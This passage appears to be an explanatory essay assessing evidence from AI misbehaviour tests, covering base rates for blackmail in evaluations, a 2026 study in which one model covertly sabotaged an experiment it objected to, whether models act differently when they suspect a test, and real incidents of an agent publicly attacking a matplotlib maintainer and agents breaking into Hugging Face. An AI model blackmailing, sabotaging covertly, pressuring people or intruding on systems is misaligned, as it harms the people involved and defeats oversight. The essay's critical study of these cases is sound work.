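The number of blackmail threats a model makes depends on how often situations like the test arise and how often the model then resorts to blackmail. Suppose that one task in ten million resembles the test and that the model attempts blackmail in 80% of those cases. In a billion tasks there would be 100 such situations and about 80 attempts. The tests estimate only the 80%, not how often such situations arise, and they probably overestimate it because real situations are messier and offer more choices. A test can therefore show that safety training has a gap, but not how much harm the gap will cause.

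Later experiments answer some of the methodological criticism. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent at a technology company objects to an experiment it has to carry out. Researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and counted the outcomes instead of relying on the most striking transcript. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly once, and the remaining ten never did in a combined 200 runs. Several models intervened without permission but told the team.

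Counting outcomes does not show that the scenario is typical, because the researchers searched for situations that produce misbehaviour and refined this one partly on Gemini. The estimate is also imprecise, because 11 out of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

Lynch and colleagues also checked how often models remarked that the situation might be a test. Gemini sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it made such a remark (58%) and in 4 of the 8 where it did not (50%). If Gemini had misbehaved only because it thought the situation wasn't real, the gap should have been much larger. But the samples are small, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

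### Incidents outside invented settings

In the same report, Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident. An AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into reversing his decision. As in the blackmail test, it tried to get its way by threatening someone's reputation. Unlike the models in the test, it could have revised its work or moved on to something else.

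The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, but they broke into a real company's computers. This makes it less reassuring if a model misbehaves only because it recognizes an artificial exercise, since the model may be wrong about where the exercise ends.

These incidents show that models do such things outside invented companies too. They don't show how often, because nobody has counted the agents that had their work rejected and did nothing. They also don't show whether stories caused the behavior. The agent that attacked the volunteer may have learned from fiction, from real quarrels on the internet, or from training that rewarded it for getting its work accepted. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the stories, as Tice and colleagues did with writing about AI in general, and then let them act in realistic conditions.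 This would require much more capable models.
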